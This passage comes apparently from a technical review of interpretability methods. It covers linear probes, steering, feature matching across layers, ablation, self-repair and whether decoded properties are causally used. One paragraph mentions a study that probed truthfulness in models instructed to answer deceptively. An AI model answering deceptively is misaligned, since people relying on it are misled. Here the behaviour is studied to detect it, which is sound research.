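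A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is wide for a shared direction, but a probe's direction also depends on its training data. Gilg and colleagues refitted the layer 32 probe five times, each time leaving out one of the five datasets that supplied the tasks. The refitted weights had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original ones. Probes from neighbouring late layers therefore differ about as much as a single layer's probe does when the training data change. This supports their description of "a single axis held stable across most of the network" for the later layers. The early probes predict the same scores from something else, perhaps the topic of the task.

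The study also contains a real case of probes that transfer despite low cosines. Gilg and colleagues gave the model six personas, including a mathematician and an evil character, and trained a separate layer 32 probe for each persona and for the default assistant. The cosines between these probes averaged only 0.09, but every probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would explain. For example, the assistant's scores correlated at −0.15 with the evil persona's, but the assistant probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's scores. Gilg and colleagues conclude that low cosines between probe weights are not evidence of different underlying features, a conclusion one would expect from Haufe's example.

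To test whether the direction influences choices, they added the probe vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. At layer 23, with a strength of 6% of the typical activation size, this shifted the probability of choosing the favoured task between about 0.01 and 0.99, depending on the sign. A random vector had no effect. They then repeated the test layer by layer, using each layer's own probe. The effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26 and collapsed above layer 35, although the probes kept predicting preferences up to layer 59.

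Layer 23 lies between the two families, so the strongest steering result is not about the late shared direction. Over much of the late block, the direction stays the same but steering along it has almost no effect. The probes came from the end-of-turn token while the steering acted on the task tokens, which complicates the comparison, but a second experiment at the end-of-turn token points the same way. Gilg and colleagues presented the same pair of tasks in the opposite order and copied the end-of-turn state from that run into the original one. Copying it at a single layer reversed the model's choice in more than half of cases between layers 28 and 34 but in almost none at layer 35, apparently because later computation had already used the information by then. From layer 35 on, the states carry the same information as those at layer 30, in roughly the same direction, but don't have the same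 effect on the choice.

The model doesn't seem to depend on this one direction, even at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing it there left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged. Accurate decoding also didn't guarantee effective steering in a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The Qwen probe was slightly more accurate (r = 0.95) than the Gemma probe, but steering shifted the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks.

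### Matching features across layers

A probe follows one property that a researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder can follow thousands of directions without anyone choosing them in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each state as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a feature, and its direction is its decoder vector. Researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer, so they have to match the features of two layers afterwards.

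*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) matches features in Gemma 2 2B by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors. It compares each feature in the residual stream after a layer with features in the stream before that layer, in the layer's attention output and in its MLP output. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests the feature was carried over. A close match only in a sublayer's output suggests the feature is new, and matches in both suggest the layer processed an existing feature. The share of carried-over features rose in the last third of the model, and fewer features came from the MLP alone after layer 18.

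This goes beyond a transfer matrix because it compares the stream with what each sublayer writes. Laptev and colleagues also tested the matches by removing a feature's presumed predecessor and checking whether the feature disappeared. Removing the closest match worked better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. When a feature had active predecessors in several places, removing one weakened the feature less, which suggests that the others could partly sustain it.

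Low cosines are much weaker evidence than high ones. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied triples of features in Pythia-160M: one in the stream after layer 7, one in the MLP output of layer 8, and a target in the stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither source feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target.

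When the MLP feature did have such a high cosine with the target, 70.2% of triples had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. So a close match usually indicates a real link, but looking only for close matches misses most links. This is geometrically plausible, because the sum of four orthogonal vectors of equal length has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them. A feature can also depend on several sources that together push it past its activation threshold. In a partial check on Gemma-3-4B, the share of strong links without a high cosine was lower, at 53.6%, so the share missed probably varies between models and layers.

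Two layers hold the same representation in a looser sense if a linear map converts one layer's version into the other's. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted maps of the form h(j) ≈ A h(i) + c between layers i and j of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. The maps explained a large share of the variance in the later states, though less when the layers were farther apart. Separately trained dictionaries therefore use capacity to relearn information that earlier layers already contain. With such a map, a probe w from the later layer becomes the probe Aᵀw at the earlier one. If Aᵀw works at the earlier layer and w does not, the later layer could hold either a re-encoded version of the earlier signal or a recomputed one.

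### Do linear readers force a fixed direction?

The late block in Gemma might seem to be something the architecture makes inevitable. The closest argument for this comes from Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Attention's value and output matrices act linearly on what they read, and so does the unembedding matrix. Suppose one such reader extracts a feature f correctly from the state h(c) in every context c. Then there is a fixed vector w for which

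w · h(c) = g(f(c))

where g assigns a number to each value of the feature. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, the left side is the same too, so the two states can differ only at right angles to w. A model that passes on the concept of France through this reader must therefore present it in the same way whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille.

The step is valid, but it adds little to the assumption that one linear reader works in every context. It also fixes the direction only across contexts, not across layers. Each layer has its own matrices, so a head in layer 10 could read a label from one coordinate and a head in layer 20 from another. At most, the argument suggests that keeping a property in one direction is useful when heads in many layers use it, because the model then doesn't have to move it. Saurez and colleagues exclude features that work through nonlinear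 gating, such as query-key matching.

Conversely, a fixed and decodable direction need not have a linear reader. It can be a by-product that nothing reads, as Rofin and colleagues found in their Othello model. Saurez and colleagues removed a linear reader in their own experiment. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. In one run, the MLP reached about 95% accuracy but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%, so the model could solve the task in a format that linear probes cannot read. In other runs, however, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded, although the output layer did not require this format.

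The incentive to keep one direction also makes it harder to tell from transfer whether a signal was preserved or recomputed. If heads in many layers read a property along the same direction, training would push any later layer that recomputes the property to write it along that direction too. Both kinds of signal would then produce the same square block, as they do in the preserving and recomputing toy networks. A block is good evidence against a wholesale change of code between its layers, but it cannot identify the layer that wrote the signal.

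## Telling preservation from recomputation

A late probe may succeed because of what the model wrote by the onset layer, because of later writes, or because of both. The layers after the onset layer can treat the early write in three ways:

- They leave it in place and add nothing about the property.
- They amplify it, which means that they read the existing copy at the same position and write more of it.
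- They derive the property again from its source tokens, the earlier tokens it came from the first time, without reading the copy.

Only the first is preservation in the strict sense, but the difference between amplifying the property and deriving it again matters more in practice. If the onset layer computes the property incorrectly, amplification passes the mistake on to every later layer, while a fresh derivation can correct it. Similarly, an edit to the state at the onset layer would last in a model that amplifies the property but could disappear in one that derives it again.

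For the Bloom levels, the first case can't be the full explanation, because the distances between the levels' averages grow across layers, which means that later writes differ by level.

### How far an early write is diluted

In most transformers, normalisation rescales what each sublayer reads but leaves the residual stream itself alone. The norm of the stream, which is the length of the vector, then grows with depth, and *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes the growth as near-exponential. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. A write that no later layer refreshes keeps its absolute size, so its share of the stream shrinks:

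share after k more layers = original share / 1.045^k

A write's share of the stream's length halves in about 16 layers. By layer 41, a write from layer 5 has 21% of its original share, so one that started at 10% of the stream's length ends up at 2%. To keep the share constant, each later layer would have to increase the current copy by about 4.5%. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the stream's length grows roughly eightfold over the whole network, so an early write's share would fall to about an eighth of its original value.

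Norm growth hurts a probe only if it increases the spread along the probe direction. If that spread grows as much as the norm does between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, a probe that starts at 97.7% accuracy falls to 66%. If the later writes are at right angles to the probe direction, accuracy doesn't change, and a stream with thousands of dimensions has many such directions. So if accuracy plateaus while the norm grows, later writes either avoid the probe direction or refresh the signal.

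The arithmetic differs in models that control the norm, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several designs that do. In the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the state after n sublayers is the sum of their outputs divided by √n, so an early write shrinks to a third of its absolute size between sublayers 10 and 90. Its share of the state would fall just as fast in an ordinary sum of independent writes of equal size, because the norm of that sum grows in proportion to √n. The rescaling therefore keeps the numbers small but doesn't protect old content from dilution.

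### Five tests and what they predict

Five tests can help separate the possibilities. As before, ℓ* is the onset layer, ℓ is a later layer, u(k) is the total write of layer k, and w is the weight vector of the probe at layer ℓ.

1. Split the late probe's score into w · h(ℓ*) and the terms w · u(k) from later layers, and see which terms separate the classes.
2. Train a new probe on each later layer's write alone.
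3. Ablate later writes and read the property at a fixed late layer, both with the old probe from the intact model and with a new one.
4. Block attention to the source tokens in every layer after ℓ*, then read the late layer.
5. Erase the signal from the state at ℓ*, and see whether a late probe can decode it again.

The preserving and recomputing toy networks introduced earlier give exact predictions. In both, layer 1 fetches the label y and writes (y, 0). Layer 2 then writes nothing in the preserving network, while in the recomputing network one head erases the old copy and another fetches the label again. Three more networks, which differ from these only in layer 2, cover the remaining possibilities:

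- In the amplifying network, layer 2 reads the first coordinate, a, and writes (a, 0).
- In the adding network, layer 2 fetches the label from the earlier token again and writes (y, 0) on top of the old copy.
- In the backup network, layer 2 fetches the label but multiplies it by 1 − |a| before writing it. It writes nothing while the first copy is intact and the full label if the first copy is missing.

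All five have the same accuracy curve. The table gives the first coordinate after layer 3, except in the column for test 2. A value of 0 means the signal is gone, and any other value lets a new probe decode the label perfectly.

| What layer 2 does | Test 1: onset part + layer 2 part | Test 2: probe on layer 2's write | Test 3: layer 2's write ablated | Test 4: source blocked after layer 1 | Test 5: signal erased after layer 1 |
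|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the copy in place | y + 0 | 50% | y | y | 0 |
| Amplifies the copy | y + y | 100% | y | 2y | 0 |
| Derives the label again and adds it | y + y | 100% | y | y | y |
| Derives the label again and erases the old copy | y + (−y + y) | 50%, but 100% for each head | y, or 0 if only the fetching head is ablated | 0 | y |
| Leaves the copy in place but has a backup | y + 0 | 50% | y | y | y |

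No single test distinguishes all five rows. Splitting the score doesn't distinguish an amplified copy from a second derivation, and routine recomputation and a backup look the same when the signal is erased. Blocking the source leaves the signal intact in the adding network because the old copy is still there, so an intact signal doesn't rule out a second derivation.

In test 3, ablating layer 2's entire write necessarily gives y in every row. If researchers remove all writes after the onset layer at one position, the late state there is the same as the onset state, so a new probe has the same accuracy as at the onset layer. The test is informative only when it removes some of the later writes and leaves others in place.

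Raimondi and Gabbrielli could run the first two tests on the states they saved, because subtracting the state after one layer from the state after the next gives the later layer's write. The other three tests require running the models again with interventions.

### Signals in the writes

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the second test to Qwen3-8B. They built word sequences that follow one of six patterns, such as ABBA, from two vocabularies with no words in common. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA. They trained a linear probe on each layer's write to identify the pattern in sequences from one vocabulary, then tested it on sequences from the other. The probes did best on writes from the middle layers, where the identity of the last visible word became harder to decode.

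The shared pattern shows that the probe hasn't only learned particular words, but not whether a middle layer copied the pattern from the residual stream or computed it from the words. A probe can decode a signal even from a write that erases it, because −y identifies the label as well as y does. The sign of w · u(k) in the first test distinguishes erasing writes from reinforcing ones.

Looking at writes separately can also uncover a signal that the rest of the stream obscures. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reads the changes between layers because subtraction weakens token-specific content already in the stream. In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) trained probes on Molmo2-ER, a 36-layer model that takes images and text, to estimate how far away each part of a scene is. Estimates were within a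 factor of 1.25 of the reference for about 80 to 84% of pixels when the probes read the sum of all MLP writes so far, but for only 66 to 75% when they read the full stream, which includes that sum.

Hackett and colleagues mainly used a small nonlinear network as their probe, but a linear probe gave the same ordering. They suspect that the large initial embeddings mask the depth signal. Through the first two-thirds of the model, the residual stream is 100 to 1,000 times as large as what any single MLP adds to it. Probe accuracy on the full stream can therefore change because the masking content changes, even if the signal stays the same.

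### Layers that cancel their neighbours

The terms in the first test can have different signs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the writes of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the writes of adjacent layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4 for some pairs. The effect was absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

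If two adjacent writes are equally large, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that the second removes a fifth of the first along the first's direction. Two independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine that far from zero. Training produces the effect, which in OLMo 7B was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the later layer responds to the earlier one. They scaled one layer's write up or down before the next layer read it, and the next layer opposed the write more strongly the larger it was, in a roughly linear relationship.

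They also measured which parts of a layer's write the next layer cancels, using the next layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in its write for a small change in its input. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the directions that carried most of the earlier write fell into two groups. For each unit it received, the next layer subtracted about one unit in the first group, which is complete deletion, and added about half a unit in the second. For layer pairs without opposition, most responses were close to zero, so the next layer left the content in place.

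Deletion, preservation and amplification therefore all occur in the same models, and an average over whole writes doesn't show which happens to a Bloom level. The same calculation could be done for a single property. For a probe direction v of length 1, vᵀJv is the amount the next layer adds along v per unit already there. At least for small changes, a value near −1 would mean deletion, near 0 preservation and above 0 amplification.

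These results are weaker evidence against preservation than they may seem, because layers that were not adjacent did not oppose each other on average. Their writes were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions, so content that survives the next layer may be fairly safe from then on. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, corrections were most frequent at numbers, punctuation and similar tokens, where the layers in more than 11 of the 31 adjacent pairs opposed each other, compared with fewer than 8 at many ordinary words. This may matter for the Bloom probes, which read the last token of a question, often a punctuation mark.

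*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found a more lasting kind of cancellation. After researchers added a vector to the residual stream, the resulting change along that vector's direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. The vector came from outside the model's normal computation, so later layers might treat the model's own signals differently.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the whole residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs in much of the first half pointed partly against the stream, as they would if they erased content. The cosine similarity turned positive around the middle, and the later layers mostly strengthened what was already there, so they would be a natural place to look for amplification. But the measurements come from ten school mathematics problems,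 and a layer can strengthen the stream as a whole while cancelling one property in it.

### Ablating the later writes

Hackett and colleagues also ran the third test on two versions of the same network: the original, Molmo2-ER, and MolmoAct2-LIBERO, which had further training to control a robot. Over the last layers, from 28 to 35, the score for decoding depth rose by 0.040 in the original and fell by 0.123 in the robot version.

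They zeroed the MLP or attention writes of three consecutive layers at a time, covering the whole network in 12 windows, and read depth at layer 35 with a new probe each time.

| Writes ablated in layers 33 to 35 | Depth score at layer 35, intact | Depth score at layer 35, ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Robot version, MLP | 0.506 | 0.584 |
| Robot version, attention | 0.506 | 0.537 |
| Original version, MLP | 0.752 | 0.767 |
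| Original version, attention | 0.752 | 0.749 |

Ablating the last MLP writes in the robot version reversed more than half of the late drop. Zeroing a write adds no information about the scene, so much of the missing depth signal must still have been available from the rest of the network. The late MLPs had either obscured it or cancelled it. In the original version, accuracy rises in the late layers, but the final score was high even without their MLP writes. This is what preservation predicts, but the ablation covered only one window and did not test anything the model wrote between the onset layer and layer 32.

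The 0.078 gain comes from a single training run of each probe, and Hackett and colleagues base their argument on the contrast between the conditions. Because they used only new probes, they also can't tell whether the recovered signal has its old format. Applying the old probe to the same ablated state would help answer this. If the new probe succeeds and the old one fails, the signal survives but its direction or scale has changed. A ranking measure such as AUROC would then show whether only the old probe's cut-off is wrong.

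Ablation can also show how much later layers depend on earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's write changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later writes considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the final prediction about as much. The late layers seem to work largely in parallel, using what is already in the stream rather than each depending on the previous layer's result. This requires the information they use to stay available to all of them, which is some support for preservation in the second half. The experiment measured the size of the changes and not their content, so it isn't evidence about any particular property.

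Skipping a layer mixes its direct and indirect effects on a later layer, because the layers in between also change their outputs. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in Qwen3-8B by subtracting an earlier layer's write from the input of one later layer and recomputing only that layer. Later layers responded most strongly to the loss of writes from the middle of the network. A strong response means that the later layer reads the earlier write. It would have to do this to amplify the write, but also to use the property for something else.

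### Cutting off the source tokens

Later layers can recompute a property only if they have access to the information it was derived from. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 12-layer GPT-2 models trained on walks through a small grid. The input alternates between place names and directions, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". In a model trained on random walks, linear probes decoded the coordinates of each place, with R² levelling off at about 0.93 at layer 8.

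They then set the states of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer and had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. The model almost always failed when they did this in an early layer, but succeeded every time from layer 8 on. It stopped depending on the direction tokens at the same depth where the probes reached their plateau. Models trained to find shortest paths kept depending on the direction tokens through all 12 layers.

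The random-walk model is the clearest case here of a plateau that doesn't depend on continued access to the original source. The evidence is incomplete because Baumgartner and colleagues measured task success rather than probe accuracy after the intervention. They also left the place-name tokens intact. By layer 8, those tokens may have held copies of the position, and later layers could have recomputed it from them.

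Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, used probes to measure the effect of blocking attention to selected image patches. In a model that takes images and text, they probed the state for each patch for the class of object it shows. Accuracy rose in the early layers of the language model and then plateaued. They chose images in which the probe mistook some patches for another class, such as ceiling for sky, and stopped every patch from attending to the patches labelled "ceiling". The probe then misclassified more patches in the middle and late layers than it did without the block. Blocking attention to the patches labelled "sky" helped the model correct its errors sooner.

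Decodability in this model's late layers depends on attention to other patches. But Wu and colleagues blocked attention in every layer, so the damage could have happened before the plateau. A test for recomputation has to start blocking attention after the onset layer. It also needs a control that blocks an equal number of unrelated tokens, because a head that can't attend to one set of tokens gives more weight to the rest.

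For the Bloom levels, the source is the whole question, so the block would have to cut the final position off from all earlier words after layer 4 in Llama, or after layer 11 in Gemma. Blocking only the verb would not be enough, because other positions may already contain information from it by then. Even with the full block, an MLP could recompute the level from information about the question already at the final position.

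The network probably has enough layers left for such a second derivation. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state of one prompt token at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an uninformative average and measured the effect on the answer. In an arithmetic problem, all the prompt's tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. If the same holds for questions from the Bloom datasets, Llama keeps using the source tokens for roughly a dozen layers after its onset layer.

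### Erasing the signal

The fifth test seems the most direct, since a signal that returns after erasure must have come from somewhere other than the erased copy. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) ran this test on BERT by removing every direction from which a linear classifier can predict a property, running the remaining layers, and training new probes on each of them.

For parts of speech, the result depended on the depth of the erasure. Later probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal after removal in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below after removal in a deeper layer. Early erasure leaves more layers to rebuild the property, and the word itself is still in the input. When the researchers replaced the word with a mask token, so that BERT had to infer its part of speech from context, removal at layer 2 was nearly permanent. Later probes reached only 33% to 42%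 accuracy, compared with about 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

A signal can also return because the erasure was incomplete. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the rest of the state may still encode the part of speech nonlinearly. Later layers could make that information linearly decodable again without going back to the source tokens. *Amnesic Probing* even found cases where probes on later layers did better after the removal than before it.

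Removing a single direction has a similar problem if the direction comes from another layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) removed the directions of 17 concepts in 29 models, which reduced the separation between sentences with and without the concept by 66.3% on average. Random directions reduced it by 0.07%. The remaining third may not come from recomputation, because Henry took each direction from one layer and, where possible, removed it at the next, where the concept's direction had an average cosine of 0.83 with it. Removing a direction at that angle leaves about 56% of the distance between the class averages, even before any later layer adds anything.

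Researchers often remove a direction at every layer so that the removal lasts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes one direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. This is a sensible way to test whether behaviour depends on the direction, but it hides any recomputation. Comparing removal at the onset layer alone with removal at every layer from the onset onward would reveal whether later layers recompute the direction.

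### Why self-repair complicates the erasure test

Even if a signal returns after being perfectly erased, this shows only that the model can produce it again when damaged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model and found that another layer then compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to compensate.

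Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually partial and varied a great deal between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two mechanisms, and neither requires the model to derive anything again:

- Ablating a head changes the norm of the final state. If the state becomes shorter, the last normalisation divides it by a smaller number, which strengthens everything that remains.
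- Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of the head's output. When the head is missing, they cancel less, and the difference looks like a repair.

Patrawala and colleagues saw a related effect between adjacent layers. Normally, the next layer partly deletes what a layer writes. When they removed that write completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction instead, partly restoring the content, most strongly in the early layers. Anyone who saw only the run with the write removed would wrongly conclude that the next layer normally reinforces the content.

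The backup network in the table is the extreme case, because its signal returns fully after erasure although layer 2 writes nothing in normal operation. Comparing the later writes in the intact and erased runs resolves the ambiguity. If w · u(k) already separates the classes in the intact model, layer k regularly contributes to the signal. If it separates them only after erasure, the signal returned through self-repair, and the intact model may well have preserved the early write.

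Another remedy is to replace the label after layer 1 with the opposite label instead of erasing it. The state still looks normal, so the model has no gap to repair. The preserving and backup networks then both end with −y, which correctly shows that the late signal comes from the early write. The recomputing network erases the false label, fetches the true one and ends with y.

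## What it means for a representation to be used

Replacing a label with its opposite shows where a late signal comes from. Separately, it can show whether the output depends on the label. In the preserving toy network, the label stays in place through layer 3, but no component has to read it.

### Use as mediation

A model uses a property at a given layer and position if changing the property's value there, with everything else held fixed, changes the output in the way the new value predicts. Let h be the state at that place, and let h′ be the same vector with only the property's value changed. F is the rest of the computation from this layer on, starting with the states at all other positions as they were. The measure m summarises the output, for instance as the difference between the scores of two possible next words. Then

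effect = m(F(h′)) − m(F(h))

In causal mediation analysis, this is an indirect effect, because the input affects the output through the state. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes how interpretability researchers apply this idea by treating each component of the network as a node in a causal graph. For a sentence that begins with "The manager", researchers can replace one component's activation with the one it has for "The managers" and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are".

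Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, reaches a similar definition from the philosophy of cognitive science. The test is to make an activation less informative about a property, leave it otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still favours a singular verb, so the change is no evidence that it was using the subject's number.

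The hardest condition to meet is that the intervention leaves other properties unchanged, since one vector encodes many of them. In another of Harding's examples, an intervention meant to remove information about whether the nouns are singular or plural also scrambles information about the sentence's grammatical structure. The model then gets the verb wrong, but perhaps only because it has lost the structure. Harding proposes training probes for other properties too and requiring their predictions to stay about the same. Nobody can list every property a state encodes, so the strength of this evidence is a matter of degree.

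*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general and less explanatory. The restriction is useful for studying what drives a model's text. A Bloom level might affect the length of an answer but not its first word, so a claim that the model uses the level has to specify which feature of the output the level affects.

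### Weaker findings

A representation can be decodable even when the model makes little use of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear maps could recover a concept's parent category from the internal states of four models. Accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. A second score, for how well the same directions controlled the models' word predictions, varied much more between models. In Qwen3 14B, the maps were often reasonably accurate, but the directions had little control over the predictions.

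Damage from an ablation also doesn't prove that the model uses the decoded property, because the ablated location can matter for unrelated reasons. If one position holds both the number a question asks about and an intermediate result that no later computation uses, ablating the whole position ruins the answer even though the intermediate result contributes nothing to it.

A direction may also influence the output only when steering moves the value along it outside its usual range. Suppose a later neuron becomes active when the value exceeds 3, but in ordinary runs the value stays between −1 and 1. Steering the value to 10 activates the neuron and changes the text, although the neuron never responds to that direction in ordinary runs. This could partly explain why steering along the preference direction in Gemma changed the model's choices but removing it hardly did. Other directions may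 also have compensated for the removal.

### Four hard cases

The definition is hard to apply in the four situations below. In each, a probe at one place predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1. The last two columns give the model's answer when the value at that place is erased and when its sign is reversed.

| Case | What the place holds | What determines the answer | Probe accuracy for y | Answer after erasing | Answer after reversing |
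|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | y | An unrelated value s | 100% | s | s |
| Correlate of the true cause | t, which equals y on 90% of inputs | t | 90% | Undetermined | −t |
| Copy already read | y | A copy that an earlier layer sent elsewhere | 100% | y | y |
| Redundant copy | y, also held at two other places | The majority of the three copies | 100% | y | y |

The answer changes only for the correlate, where y is not the cause. It stays the same in the other three cases, even though the model relies on y in two of them. Intervening once in one place can therefore make it look as if the model relies on y when it doesn't, or doesn't rely on y when it does. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to vary the inputs, the layer and the number of places they change.

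### By-products

The first clear evidence that networks encode properties they don't need came from older models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

The probes still distinguished past from present tense on new sentences. For a network that averages its states over the sentence, probe accuracy was 82.8% when the network was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, with chance at 50%. Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. With random initial embeddings, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still nearly equal and above chance.

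Ravichander and colleagues then built a task in which the property was random noise. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings contained a "c" at a random later position. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate when the network had fewer hidden units, which suggests that spare capacity makes a network more likely to encode properties it doesn't need.

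These networks were not transformers, and the probes had a hidden layer, so they could detect information that a linear probe would miss. The experiments show that a probe can be just as accurate when the training task gives a network no reason to encode the property. But they included no interventions on the states, so they do not rule out that a later component responded to tense.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did intervene, on a task whose possible intermediate results they could write down. A small transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give that digit of N in base B:

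answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 12.5, which rounds down to 12, and the answer is 12. Three 10-layer models, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

The formula suggests a procedure in stages, and the probe results were consistent with it. At the position of the digit D, linear probes recovered B^D with R² = 1.00 after the first layer and the quotient N / B^D with R² = 0.96 at layer 2. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50 for the same two quantities. But probes also decoded the quantities fairly well from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

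The answer depends on this position. When Darade and Thorat stopped the output positions from attending to it in every layer, accuracy fell to 32%. Even together with the probe results, this doesn't prove that the model computes the quotient there and sends it to the output.

To find out what the output positions receive from D's position, they replaced only what those positions read there with the matching content from a donor prompt. Each donor differed from the original prompt in one of the three inputs and had a different correct answer.

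| What differs in the donor | Share of outputs that match the original answer | Share that match the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

A donor with N = 100 would have supplied a quotient of 6.25 instead of 12.5. If the output positions relied on the quotient from this route, such a swap should have changed the answers, but it never did. The model uses the value of D from this position.

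The model could still compute a quotient at the output positions, since Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there. They did look for other routes by removing as many attention connections as they could without losing much accuracy. Keeping about 28% of the connections between positions was enough for 93.4% accuracy, and in this reduced network N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate routes. The quotient at D's position therefore looks like a by-product. Darade and Thorat suggest that weights shared across positions could produce it, which is the mechanism Rofin and colleagues measured in their Othello model.

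### Correlates of the true cause

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. If the output depends on the correlate, changing activations along the probe's direction may well change the output and seem to confirm that the model uses the property.

Inputs on which a decoded property and its correlate differ can show which one the model uses. In the table above, t and y differ on 10% of inputs, and the answer follows t on those inputs. For Bloom levels, the likely correlate is the verb. "List three ways to redesign this experiment" has a typical *Remember* verb but asks for something closer to *Create*. If changing the decoded level changes only the style of the answer that goes with the verb, the model is using phrasing rather than cognitive demand.

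The probe's weights don't identify the cause either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truthfulness probe into sparse autoencoder features and tested them on models instructed to answer truthfully or deceptively. The features most aligned with the probe's direction were not necessarily those that affected the models' behaviour. The researchers identified substantially more of the causal features when they also considered how the features activated, but they still needed interventions to distinguish these from mere readouts.

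In one extreme case, a direction that affected a model's performance was worse for decoding than a random direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. For each model, they computed the direction from its average representation of images to its average representation of text, and removed this direction while the model solved problems posed only in text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing it at layer 8 reduced performance on a task about coloured objects, relative to a logic task, more than removing any of 100 random directions did.

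They also trained probes at that layer to tell prompts about following a route from prompts about Boolean expressions. A probe on the full state was always right. A probe given only the state's position along the causal direction reached 54%, barely above chance, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%. The full-state probe's perfect score came from vocabulary. The two kinds of prompt use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "False" in the other, so almost any direction separates them.

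A model may also seem not to use information when the probe has decoded only a correlate of it. Zhang and colleagues calculated whether each route ended ahead of or behind its starting point. In Emu3, another model trained on text and images, a probe predicted this with 90.4% accuracy, against 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. Yet the model answered only 12% to 18% of the route questions correctly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it has the information but doesn't use it. However, the probe did best at the embedding layer, before the model could have followed the instructions step by step. This suggests that the probe relied on surface cues in the wording, and the model may have had only those cues to use.

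### Copies that stay after the model has read them

A property often remains decodable at a position long after other positions have stopped using it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) showed this in 12-layer BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. The model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [gap] to the movies" with a verb that agrees with "boy".

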